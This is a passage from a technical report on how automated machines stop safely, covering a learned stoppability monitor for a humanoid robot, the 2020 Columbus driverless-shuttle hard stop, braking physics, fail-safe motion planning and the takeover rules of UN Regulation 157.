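They define the stoppability of a state as the probability that a robot starting its fallback from that state will reach a stable standing pose within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding its joint limits. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. The state includes the robot's joint positions, its movement and its place in the room.

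Which states are stoppable depends on the fallback the robot uses. In this study, the fallback brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position, without using any information about the surroundings.

Finding out whether the robot can stop safely from a given state requires trying it. This is impractical on a real robot because nobody can place it directly in mid-stride, and failed attempts could wreck it. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the robot's states during its normal task and loaded them into a simulator. They ran the fallback from each state and labelled the state safe if the robot ended up standing and unsafe if it fell or collided with something. They trained the network on these labels to estimate the chance of a safe stop from any state.

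Most states are easy to classify, so labelling them all at the same density wastes simulation time. The researchers' method, called PRISM, concentrates on the difficult ones:

1. Label states from three runs of the task at regular intervals, and train a first version of the monitor.
2. Test the monitor on a fixed set of labelled states and find where its errors are largest, which is mostly near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states.
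3. Record three more runs, sampling densely in those regions and sparsely elsewhere, and simulate a stop from each sampled state.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

In simulation, the first version of the monitor recognised 93.8% of safe states and 70.0% of unsafe ones. After 17 rounds and 7,339 labelled states, the monitor recognised 94.3% of safe states and 87.9% of unsafe ones. A monitor trained on a similar number of evenly spaced states recognised 78.3% of unsafe states, and using 12,564 evenly spaced states raised this to 89.2%. PRISM therefore came close to the best even-spacing result with about 40% fewer labelled states.

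In the evenly sampled data, 29% of the simulated states and 35% of those from the real robot were labelled unsafe. So, according to the simulator, pressing the button at a random moment in this task would have caused an unsafe stop about one time in three.

The two studies measure different outcomes, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the 12 successful stops in the Siemens cell. Sun and colleagues say that in their unsafe cases, the legs typically stayed put and the upper body hit something as the arms moved to their default position. The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, next to the conveyor. Ding and colleagues reported whether the robot stayed standing, and used a different fallback. The PRISM results are therefore mostly about arms hitting furniture, and are less informative about falls than the study's motivation suggests. A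 fallback that first drew the arms back from the conveyor might let the robot stop safely from many of these states.

### How well the monitor works on a real robot

Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on five new runs of the real robot. It recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones. The labels appear to come from replaying the recorded states in the simulator, so these figures measure the monitor's agreement with simulated stops, which may differ from real ones.

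The researchers regard the low figure for safe states as desirable caution because a fall is far worse than a false alarm, though they acknowledge that cautious thresholds lead to frequent interventions. The comparison holds for any single alarm, but a monitor that flags 30% of safe states would interrupt the work constantly. Each interruption is another stop with its own risk, and it gives workers another reason to want the monitor switched off.

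Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. These are the results in simulation:

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.49 | 78.56% | 98.44% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
| 0.55 | 96.82% | 89.14% |
| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

Lowering the threshold here makes the monitor more cautious, which is the opposite of what the definition implies, so the threshold probably applies to a score for danger rather than safety. The scores also seem to be bunched together, because lowering the threshold from 0.49 to 0.47 adds false alarms for another 16.5% of safe states. This makes the scores hard to read as literal probabilities, and a small drift in them could change the robot's behaviour a lot.

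The monitor still worked well when the simulated joints and motors were changed, but not when the simulated floor had more friction than in training. On those floors it recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. Sun and colleagues explain that a foot normally slips a little during a hard stop, which absorbs some of the robot's momentum. On a high-friction floor the foot sticks, and the momentum tips the robot over the foot's edge. More states were also unsafe on these floors, 36.8% compared with 30.5%.

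To trigger stops, the monitor has to act while a stop would still succeed, because starting the fallback is the wrong response once the robot can no longer stop safely. But this robot normally enters states where it can't stop safely when it picks things up, so a monitor that kept it out of those states would also keep it from doing its job. Sun and colleagues propose improving the fallback, or adding a recovery step that first brings the robot back to a state where it can stop safely. They also leave connecting the monitor to the switch between normal operation and fallback for future work.

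### Whether 99% accuracy meets safety integrity level 2

Sun and colleagues confuse two quantities when they argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of four grades for how dependably a safety function works. Their result would be important if it were true, because buyers and regulators of industrial machinery rely on these grades.

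IEC 61508 defines SIL 2 as between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for a function that works continuously or is needed often. The monitor's accuracy is the share of test states it classifies correctly, not a rate per hour. Converting between the two requires knowing how often the robot gets into dangerous states.

Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor has one chance to detect it. At its most cautious setting in the table, the monitor misses 0.62% of unsafe states, which gives 0.0062 dangerous failures per hour, about 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. (The text of the study gives the accuracy as 99.73% at one point, which would still put the failure rate at 2,700 times the limit.) In practice, the monitor checks the state many times a second, but successive states are nearly identical, so if it misses one it will probably miss the next few too. The robot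 also enters unsafe states much more than once an hour if it keeps picking things up from a conveyor.

The 99% figure may come from another part of the standard. For functions needed no more than once a year, SIL 2 allows failure on 0.1% to 1% of demands. That range might apply to an airbag-like function, but not to a monitor that checks every step.

Even a much better score wouldn't be enough for SIL 2, which also requires evidence about hardware faults, how the developers prevented software errors, and what happens when the monitor's own sensors or computer fail. The simulator test that produced the 99.38% figure provides none of this evidence, and the figure comes from a setting where the monitor rejects 38% of safe states.

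Five months after the PRISM study, Ding and colleagues made a more modest claim. They expect such a monitor to reduce the remaining risk, but say that because it learns from data, it doesn't by itself provide the failure rate or the evidence of fault detection that certification needs. Three of the four, including Ding, had also worked on PRISM. Their later position seems right. Developers could still use the monitor to find the moments in a task when a stop would fail, and then redesign the task or the fallback around them.

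### The missing standard

Certification would be easier if a standard specified what to prove. In a notice about the original proposal for such a standard, BSI explains the gap in existing ones. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

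The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. ISO defines its scope as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. The drafters chose this category because they struggled to agree on what a humanoid is, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

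The standard is still a committee draft under consultation. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. ISO's member countries will vote after the consultation, and the organisers aim to publish the standard around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard.

The first part covers only the robots. A separate second part will cover how to integrate them into a workplace, including questions such as where to put the light curtain. The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also leaves out loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid.

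China may have binding rules at about the same time. Its industry ministry has published plans to draft nine compulsory standards for humanoids within 18 months, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026).

### Cages, crouching and controlled falls

Meanwhile, the simplest solution is to keep people away. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The cage keeps people out of the way if a robot falls. It also gives the robot time to stop before anyone gets near, provided that opening the door triggers a stop and the robot works far enough from the door. But a caged robot loses much of the advantage of its human shape, which is that it can work in spaces built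 for people.

Agility intends Digit 5 to work without a cage. The robot moves aside or waits when it detects someone at a distance. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. A separate safety controller triggers these responses. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the aim is to get beyond a robot that simply switches off and has to be restarted.

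A humanoid robot can address the fail-passive gap by sitting down. This lowers its centre of mass, so a fall would do less harm. If the seated position is stable without power, the robot can then switch off its motors, because it no longer needs constant control to stay in a safe state. But it has to keep its balance on the way down, so the gap remains until it is seated. It also needs clear space to sit in, and a person standing very close may be in that space.

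Digit 5 uses Nvidia computing hardware intended for safety functions. Velagapudi says this hardware is part of the safety case that Agility is still assembling. It could address one weakness in the Siemens cell, where the onboard computer had no safety rating, but it wouldn't by itself show how often the balancing software fails. Agility plans to make the robot generally available by the end of 2027, several months before the ISO standard is due, so early customers may have to judge the evidence without the standard.

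Another approach is to accept that the robot will sometimes fall and to control how it does. The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80 kg two-legged robot called 4NE1. If a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, which the company's founder, David Reger, compares to a building imploding. A robot that folds up on the spot endangers a much smaller area than one that topples at full length.

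Ding and colleagues cite 2002 research that applied *ukemi*, the judo art of falling safely, to a two-legged robot. That research was meant to protect the robot, and the fall that damages a robot least may not be the safest for a person next to it. A controlled fall also usually needs working motors, so it is more useful when a knee fails than when the battery dies. Reger's description is a maker's account of its own product and is not backed by published trials.

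Some companies avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, in California, puts long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Such a robot can cut power to its wheels without falling over, but its arms still need brakes and it can stop in somebody's way. Stairs are harder for it, but most factories and warehouses have flat floors.

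## A low-speed shuttle that braked too hard

On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle carrying two passengers through Linden, a residential part of Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 miles per hour (11.4 km/h) without hitting anything. The stop made one passenger slide off her seat onto the floor, and she sought medical attention.

The shuttle was an EZ10, made by the French company EasyMile. It follows a fixed route at up to 15 mph with a human operator on board. Smart Columbus, the city's transport programme, had started the Linden service that month after 115 safety and operational tests. Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024) attributes the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. The shuttle has a "safety chain", a set of rules that must all hold while it drives. The deviation broke one of these, so the shuttle stopped, as programmed.

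Five days later, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), suspended passenger service on EasyMile's US shuttles. Insurance Journal (2020) reports 16 shuttles in 10 states. Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people* reports 16 cities instead, which is hard to reconcile with 16 shuttles, since Linden alone had two.

EasyMile defended the stop as "the safest response" in *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension* and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly.

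### What a gentler stop would have cost

The shuttle was travelling at 3.2 metres per second. Its braking distance is v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. If it braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyres on a dry road, it would stop in 0.4 seconds and 0.6 metres. At a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it would stop in 1.1 seconds and 1.7 metres, about one metre farther.

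That makes EasyMile's claim hard to accept. A slight steering deviation is unlikely to do much damage in one metre at jogging pace, unless someone is standing right beside the vehicle. The software couldn't determine whether the deviation was the start of something worse, which was a reason to stop promptly, but the shuttle could have begun a gentle stop just as promptly. EasyMile also says it later modified the command that caused the stop.

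### Passengers and loads

When the shuttle brakes, only friction, a belt or a handhold slows the people inside. If friction with a smooth seat can slow a passenger at no more than 3 metres per second squared, the passenger stays put in the gentle stop. In the hard stop, the shuttle stops in 0.6 metres but the passenger needs 1.7, so the passenger slides forward about a metre and leaves the seat.

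A parcel on the floor slides in the same way, and a tall load can tip over. The load starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds g times half its depth divided by the height of its centre of mass. A box 40 cm deep with its centre of mass 60 cm up starts to tip at 3.3 metres per second squared. A standing passenger who isn't holding on can topple in much the same way.

*Crash Safety Considerations for Speed-Limited ADS Shuttles* (Reichert, Kan and Park, 2024), published by NHTSA, reports simulations of a crash-test dummy the size of an average man in a shuttle braking from 56 km/h at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 g (about 5, 7 and 10 metres per second squared). With a three-point belt, the loads on the dummy were far below the levels that indicate injury in crash tests, whichever way the seat faced.

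For unbelted dummies, the results depended on the seat and the space around it. At 1.0 g, a side-facing dummy on a bench 40 cm from the shuttle's interior surface hit its head but stayed on the bench. At 80 cm, it missed the surface, rolled over the armrest and ended up on the floor. A forward-facing dummy with more space in front slid completely off the bench. The loads on these seated dummies were still small, but standing dummies had noticeable chest compression.

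These simulations started at about five times the Columbus shuttle's speed, so they are more severe in that respect. But they used an average-sized male dummy, which is a poor stand-in for a frail passenger. A stop can hurt a passenger just as badly when it is justified. In July 2019, a similar shuttle stop in Utah injured a 76-year-old man, according to FOX 13. The state's transport department said an obstacle had appeared and the shuttle had responded correctly.

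### The car behind

Hard braking also endangers whoever is following. As an illustration, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 12.1 metres. The follower covers 20.8 metres while reacting and 16.1 metres while braking, a total of 36.9 metres. To avoid a collision, the follower must start at least 24.9 metres behind the leader.

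If the leader brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of 6.75 metres. Comparing the follower's stopping distance with the leader's 32.2 metres gives only 4.8 metres, which is too short because the follower ends up braking harder than the leader and the cars are closest while both are still moving. In the 1.5 seconds before the follower reacts, the leader loses 4.5 metres per second and the gap shrinks by 3.4 metres. It shrinks by another 3.4 metres before the speeds match.

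| Leader's braking (m/s²) | Gap the follower needs | As time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 m | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 13 m | 0.9 s |
| 5 | 18 m | 1.3 s |
| 6 | 21 m | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 25 m | 1.8 s |

A driver who keeps two seconds behind the leader avoids a collision in every row. A driver one second behind, which is common in city traffic, avoids one if the leader brakes at 3 or 4 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², that driver has hardly begun to brake before hitting it at about 41 km/h. This danger is one argument for limiting how hard a car may brake in a minimal risk manoeuvre.

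### Hit while stopped, or hit because it stopped

In the one-second example, the follower hits the leader less than 0.2 seconds after the leader stops. A crash report could accurately describe the leader as stationary, even though its hard braking helped cause the crash. To tell the two kinds of collision apart, investigators need the time between the start of braking and the impact, the deceleration, and the reason for the stop.

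A Las Vegas collision belongs to the other kind. According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, a driverless shuttle had almost stopped about 3 metres from a reversing truck when the shuttle's attendant pressed an emergency stop button. The attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver, who kept reversing. The truck's front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle had stopped, causing minor damage. Gentler braking wouldn't have helped, but backing away might have. Cars also ran into the back of robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan in 2026.

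A case involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is closer to the one-second example. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 after two motorcyclists rear-ended Zoox test vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. Zoox changed the software through a recall the following year.

Rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of an automated fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, even if the automated vehicles are no more likely to be hit from behind in a given mile. Suppose that human drivers have ten crashes per million miles, and that in three of them another vehicle hits theirs from behind. An automated fleet on the same roads has four crashes per million miles, including three of this kind. The share is 30% for the human drivers and 75% for the fleet, but the rate per mile is the same. A fair comparison uses the rate per mile on similar roads at similar speeds. It also accounts for differences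 in reporting, because companies running automated vehicles must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers often settle privately.

Traffic law generally requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so an automated car that brakes hard for no reason may escape most of the blame when it is hit from behind. Automated cars could therefore often brake needlessly and still have a low share of at-fault crashes.

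### Braking for nothing

When a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, drivers call it phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some robotaxi passengers have also experienced sudden stops.

The Columbus shuttle braked in response to a real deviation, so this wasn't quite phantom braking. But Smart Columbus says that the shuttle can also stop if its sensors pick up insects or another vehicle's exhaust. Weight distribution and road conditions can also cause a stop by making it harder for the shuttle to satisfy its safety chain.

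Part of the problem is that the rules lead to a single response. If an insect and a child both trigger a full emergency stop, the designer can reduce needless stops only by making the sensors less sensitive or loosening the rules, and either change risks missing the child. The warehouse robot in Negri's hazard analysis was also limited to a single response.

### Planning the stop before it is needed

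In another approach, the vehicle works out a safe way to stop before it needs one. It repeats the calculation several times a second and checks each result against what other road users might do.

The aim is to keep out of inevitable collision states, from which every possible movement of the vehicle eventually leads to a collision. For example, a car doing 50 km/h that can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared needs 12.1 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall and has no room to steer around it, it is already in an inevitable collision state, even though it won't touch the wall for more than half a second. A planner that checks only for collisions now or in the next few tenths of a second can drive the car into such a state without detecting it.

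Finding all of these states is too slow to do while driving. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff instead compute a smaller set of states that are certainly safe. A state is in this set if the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead to avoid it by braking or by swerving into the next lane, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop.

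Their method adds a safety check to whatever software normally plans the driving. Each planning cycle works as follows:

1. The normal planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker predicts everything that they could legally do, and the space they could occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still reach safety.
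4. It plans a fail-safe trajectory from that point, ending in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car follows the new trajectory. If it fails, the car keeps to the previous one, which already ends in a fail-safe trajectory.

The proof of safety works by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either has a new checked trajectory or still has the old one, so it always has a safe way to stop. Magdici and Althoff's earlier planner, described in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, also kept a collision-free emergency stop ready.

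To make the fallback more comfortable, the planner also penalises strong deceleration and sudden changes in it, which tends to spread the braking out evenly. But Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory at the last possible moment, reasoning that designers usually want safety systems to intervene as late as possible. This makes interventions fewer but harsher. A shuttle with standing passengers should probably start the fallback earlier.

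Swerving also works better than braking when the car starts to avoid an obstacle late. In the test settings, the car could brake at up to 4 metres per second squared and accelerate sideways at up to 8, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, it needs about 28 metres to avoid a stationary object by braking but only 17 by changing lanes.

### Tests with a real car

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the normal planner with one designed to drive dangerously, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car at about 10 metres per second without reacting to it. At the last safe moment, the BMW switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the foam car.

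In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a foam pedestrian stood by the lane and the software simulated it stepping out. The researchers timed this so that braking alone would be too late. The BMW changed lanes and then stopped, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 metres per second squared (about half a g). A standing shuttle passenger might well have fallen over. The test shows that the car could follow its planned escape, but tells us less about whether passengers could tolerate it.

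The researchers also recorded human drivers in dense traffic around Munich and calculated afterwards when the checker would have intervened. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks. It found a new fail-safe trajectory in 98.36% of them and would have fallen back on the old one in the other 101.

Pek and Althoff reviewed each case and judged a little under half to be justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 or so were needless. Most of those occurred because the software didn't account for right-of-way rules and so allowed for movements that other drivers weren't entitled to make. About a quarter came from failures of the mathematical solver. The rest came from a single car that turned into a parking area outside the map, after which the software treated that car as able to drive anywhere.

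The longest needless intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff say that passengers wouldn't immediately have recognised it. That seems optimistic, because at the drives' average speed of 12.3 metres per second, it means decelerating at about 2 metres per second squared, which most people would feel. It is still much gentler than an emergency stop, and the car would have resumed normal driving as soon as it found a new safe trajectory. The shuttle's safety chain had no such intermediate response between normal driving and an emergency stop.

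The guarantee also depends on other road users obeying the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this standard "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as others keep to the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff's planner ignores vehicles behind it in its own lane because they are supposed to keep their distance. It could therefore brake in front of the one-second follower and still count as safe. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly criticises fail-safe methods that rely on others complying, since the fail-safe manoeuvre itself might provoke a collision.

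A fail-safe trajectory is useful only if the vehicle can follow it, and the Columbus fault was in the steering. A gentle stop also needs a working computer. Schrick and colleagues point out that several popular robot control frameworks run as a single process on one computer, so a fault in that computer could leave the robot unable to reach a safe state in a controlled way. A designer would need to store the latest fail-safe trajectory somewhere that survives such a fault, with a simple controller to carry it out.

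### More than one way out

Later planners also keep a fallback ready but differ in what they do when planning fails. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies this approach to hidden road users, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. The car follows an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever the other road users might be by then. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback it already has.

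*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes what a car can do when its planner runs out of time. The car can use the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished calculation, reuse a safe part of the previous solution, or follow a separately planned trajectory to a stop.

Having several fallbacks matters most on slippery roads. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.25, a car can brake at only about 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) tested fallback methods in a highway scenario with a patch of black ice and an obstacle. At 10 metres per second, methods whose only fallback was to stop failed in 62% to 78% of trials. A method that could choose between stopping, changing lanes to either side and continuing as planned had no failures. For some methods, always changing lanes to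 the same side worked better than braking, but it still failed in some trials because the lane could be occupied. The scenario favours steering over braking, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary roads, but the results show that stopping can be the wrong fallback even when an obstacle is real.

Some recent planners have moved towards gentler stops, but *Mosaic* (2026) raises the deceleration of its emergency stop from 4.05 to 8 metres per second squared. It combines a rule-based planner with a learned one and checks the trajectories they propose. If none passes, the car makes the emergency stop, which doesn't have to pass the check. In the following-car example, the harder braking increases the gap the follower needs from about 13 to 25 metres. Braking this hard may well be right for a last resort, provided the planner rarely needs it.

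### When hard braking is right

The case for braking hard at once is strongest when a person is in the vehicle's path. Suppose someone steps out 20 metres ahead of an automated car that is doing 50 km/h and takes 0.3 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops almost 4 metres short of the person. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it hits the person at about 36 km/h. Hard braking risks a rear-end collision, but the people in a following car have belts, airbags and a crumple zone to protect them, unlike the pedestrian.

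The same applies to the shuttle, but over a much shorter distance. From 7.1 mph, with the same reaction time, it needs 1.6 metres to stop hard and 2.6 metres to stop gently. A gentle stop is enough if the person is more than 2.6 metres away, but if they are any closer, the shuttle should brake as hard as it can.

In practice, the vehicle often isn't sure what it has detected. It should then brake hard if

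p × H > S

where p is the probability that a person is in the path, H is the harm that hard braking would prevent if so, and S is the harm that the hard stop would do. If H is 1,000 times S, hard braking is worth it at any probability above 0.1%. This is a good argument for tolerating many false alarms, and it probably explains why designers of early shuttles did so. But it applies only where braking hard prevents more harm than braking gently. For a slight steering deviation on a clear road, H is close to zero.

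A vehicle can also brake moderately at first while it checks. If the car in the example braked at 3 metres per second squared for the first 0.3 seconds and then at 8, it would need about 2.5 metres more and would still stop in time. If the person had been 17 metres away, the car would have hit them, but braking hard immediately would have avoided the collision. So checking first makes sense only when the vehicle has more than enough distance to stop.

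### Getting the shuttles back into service

NHTSA's suspension worked like a lockout on the whole fleet. It stopped the shuttles from carrying the public but let them keep driving on public roads for testing. In May 2020, the agency approved EasyMile's plan to return the shuttles to service, with six corrective actions. According to Fox Business, these included a software update to prevent the conditions that led to the Columbus stop.

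EasyMile adjusted the safety-chain rules, within existing safety limits, to make sudden stops less frequent. The shuttles also got seat belts, more warning signs and audio announcements that they might stop suddenly. Operators received more training and another manual remote control, and EasyMile had to monitor their performance. Smart Columbus (2020) said the changes would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

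The belts may have been the most useful of these measures. They protect passengers whether or not a stop is justified, and by lowering S they let designers keep hard braking for the cases that need it. But they work only if people wear them, and NHTSA let local operators decide how to manage that. A warning sign helps passengers who read it and have something to hold on to.

The software change is harder to judge, because loosening a rule can remove necessary stops as well as needless ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes reporting both how often a robot collides and how often it uses its fallbacks, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful. For a shuttle, the two figures would show whether fewer stops had led to more collisions, although with so few vehicles it could take years to tell.

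An independent panel convened by Smart Columbus said operators should generally leave the shuttle where it is after an incident unless a supervisor or the police tell them to move it, in which case they should drive it only in manual mode. They should also tell passengers what is happening and put an orange warning triangle on the road for the traffic behind. Leaving the shuttle in place preserves evidence and prevents a faulty system from driving off, but it prolongs the risk that someone will run into it.

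Passengers couldn't return to the Linden shuttles straight away, even with an approved plan. The pandemic had interrupted services, and the local company that supplied the operators had gone out of business, so Smart Columbus had to find another.

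## A motorway car that hands control back to its driver

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway but need a person in the driver's seat who will take over when the car signals. SAE, an engineering society, calls this Level 3 on its 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024), a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, compares it with the levels on either side. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver may read, eat or rest until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help anywhere it is designed to operate.

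When a Level 3 car has a problem at 130 km/h, it keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and stops by itself if nobody responds. It can't do what the Linden shuttle did, because a sudden stop would leave it standing in fast traffic.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems, contains the main international rules for this handover. The systems work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited them to 60 km/h, which is enough for a traffic jam. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

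### What makes the car ask

The car's request for the driver to take over is called a transition demand. For a predictable event, such as reaching the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must make the demand early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. If it detects an unexpected problem on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a truck, it must make the demand immediately. The same applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

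The driver can also cause a transition demand by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the seat belt, pressing a pedal firmly enough or switching on the indicator.

The car must also check that the driver is still able to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must make a transition demand.

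Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving the last sign of being awake, and the car takes as long as the regulation allows before demanding that the driver take over. The car takes 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warns for 15 seconds, and waits another 10 after the demand. At 130 km/h, it travels almost 2 km in those 55 seconds before it begins to brake. A good system would detect closed eyes much sooner, and the regulation lets it treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

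### Ten seconds, then the brakes

If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or something the driver can feel. It also switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, it escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
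3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights.
4. It slows down, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, and comes to a standstill.

During the first 10 seconds the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it. A car that stays at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, covers 361 metres in that time. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared then takes 9 seconds and another 163 metres.

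| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4 s, 35 m | 14 s, 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 7 s, 96 m | 17 s, 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9 s, 163 m | 19 s, 524 m |

So for an exit, the car has to issue a takeover request at least 524 metres ahead if it is to hold its speed at 130 km/h. It may not detect roadworks until it is much closer. In that case it can't continue at full speed for 10 seconds, and the regulation separately requires it to be able to stop for a blocked lane.

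The limit of 4 metres per second squared protects the traffic behind. At motorway speed, the driver behind in the shuttle example would need a gap of about 14 metres, or less than half a second of driving.

The car may exceed this limit briefly, for example to jolt the driver into paying attention. It may also brake harder, and skip the 10-second wait, after a severe failure such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Under the regulation, the system may no longer be able to meet its requirements in these cases, but it should still aim to hand control safely to the driver.

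If a collision is imminent, the car instead performs an emergency manoeuvre, in which it may brake as hard as it can or swerve. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

### Taking the wheel

The driver can take over at any point in the sequence by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating, if the input is strong enough that it probably isn't accidental. After the car issues a takeover demand, taking hold of the wheel can also be enough, but the car must first confirm that the driver is attentive. It can do this by checking that the driver is looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

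Checking that the driver is looking at the road is sensible, since a startled person may grab the wheel before looking up. But the check shows only where the driver is looking, and a driver who has been facing the road for one second may not yet know that a motorcycle is coming up on the left.

After the handover, the car may not switch to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It may help with small steering corrections that fade out, and automatic emergency braking stays on. The rule presumably exists so that the driver doesn't assume the car is still doing some of the driving.

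### Straight ahead, in the lane, or out of it

ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, classifies the straight stop as type 1 and the in-lane stop as type 2. Other manoeuvres take the car out of its lane, for example onto the hard shoulder.

The straight stop only requires braking, while the in-lane stop also requires the car to follow the road. The difference matters more at higher speeds. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that travels straight for a distance d drifts sideways by about d² / 2,000 metres. From 60 km/h, it stops in 35 metres and drifts 0.6 metres, so it may well stay in its lane. From 130 km/h, it stops in 163 metres and drifts 13 metres, which would take it across several lanes or off the road. At motorway speed on a curve, a straight stop is therefore a last resort for a car that can no longer steer or find its lane.

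ISO sets out basic principles for deciding which type of manoeuvre a car can perform in a given situation. It does not cover how the car should detect failures and decide to begin a manoeuvre, because there are many possible causes and the industry has not generally agreed on how to classify them.

Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, including traffic, weather and any failures of its own. It should change lanes to get there if necessary and if it can. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. If it can't detect the lane markings, it follows a path suited to the road and the surrounding traffic.

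Under the United Nations text, the car must generally wait 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins a lane change, although it may go sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end. It has to replace the hazard lights with the indicator while it changes lanes, then switch them back on. It must also check that it won't force an approaching vehicle to brake too hard.

The regulation allows smaller gaps in a minimal risk manoeuvre than in an ordinary lane change. Suppose the car is doing 90 km/h and another vehicle is coming up in the next lane to the right at 160 km/h. The gap it needs is

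(v₂ − v₁) × B + (v₂ − v₁)² / 2A + v₁ × C

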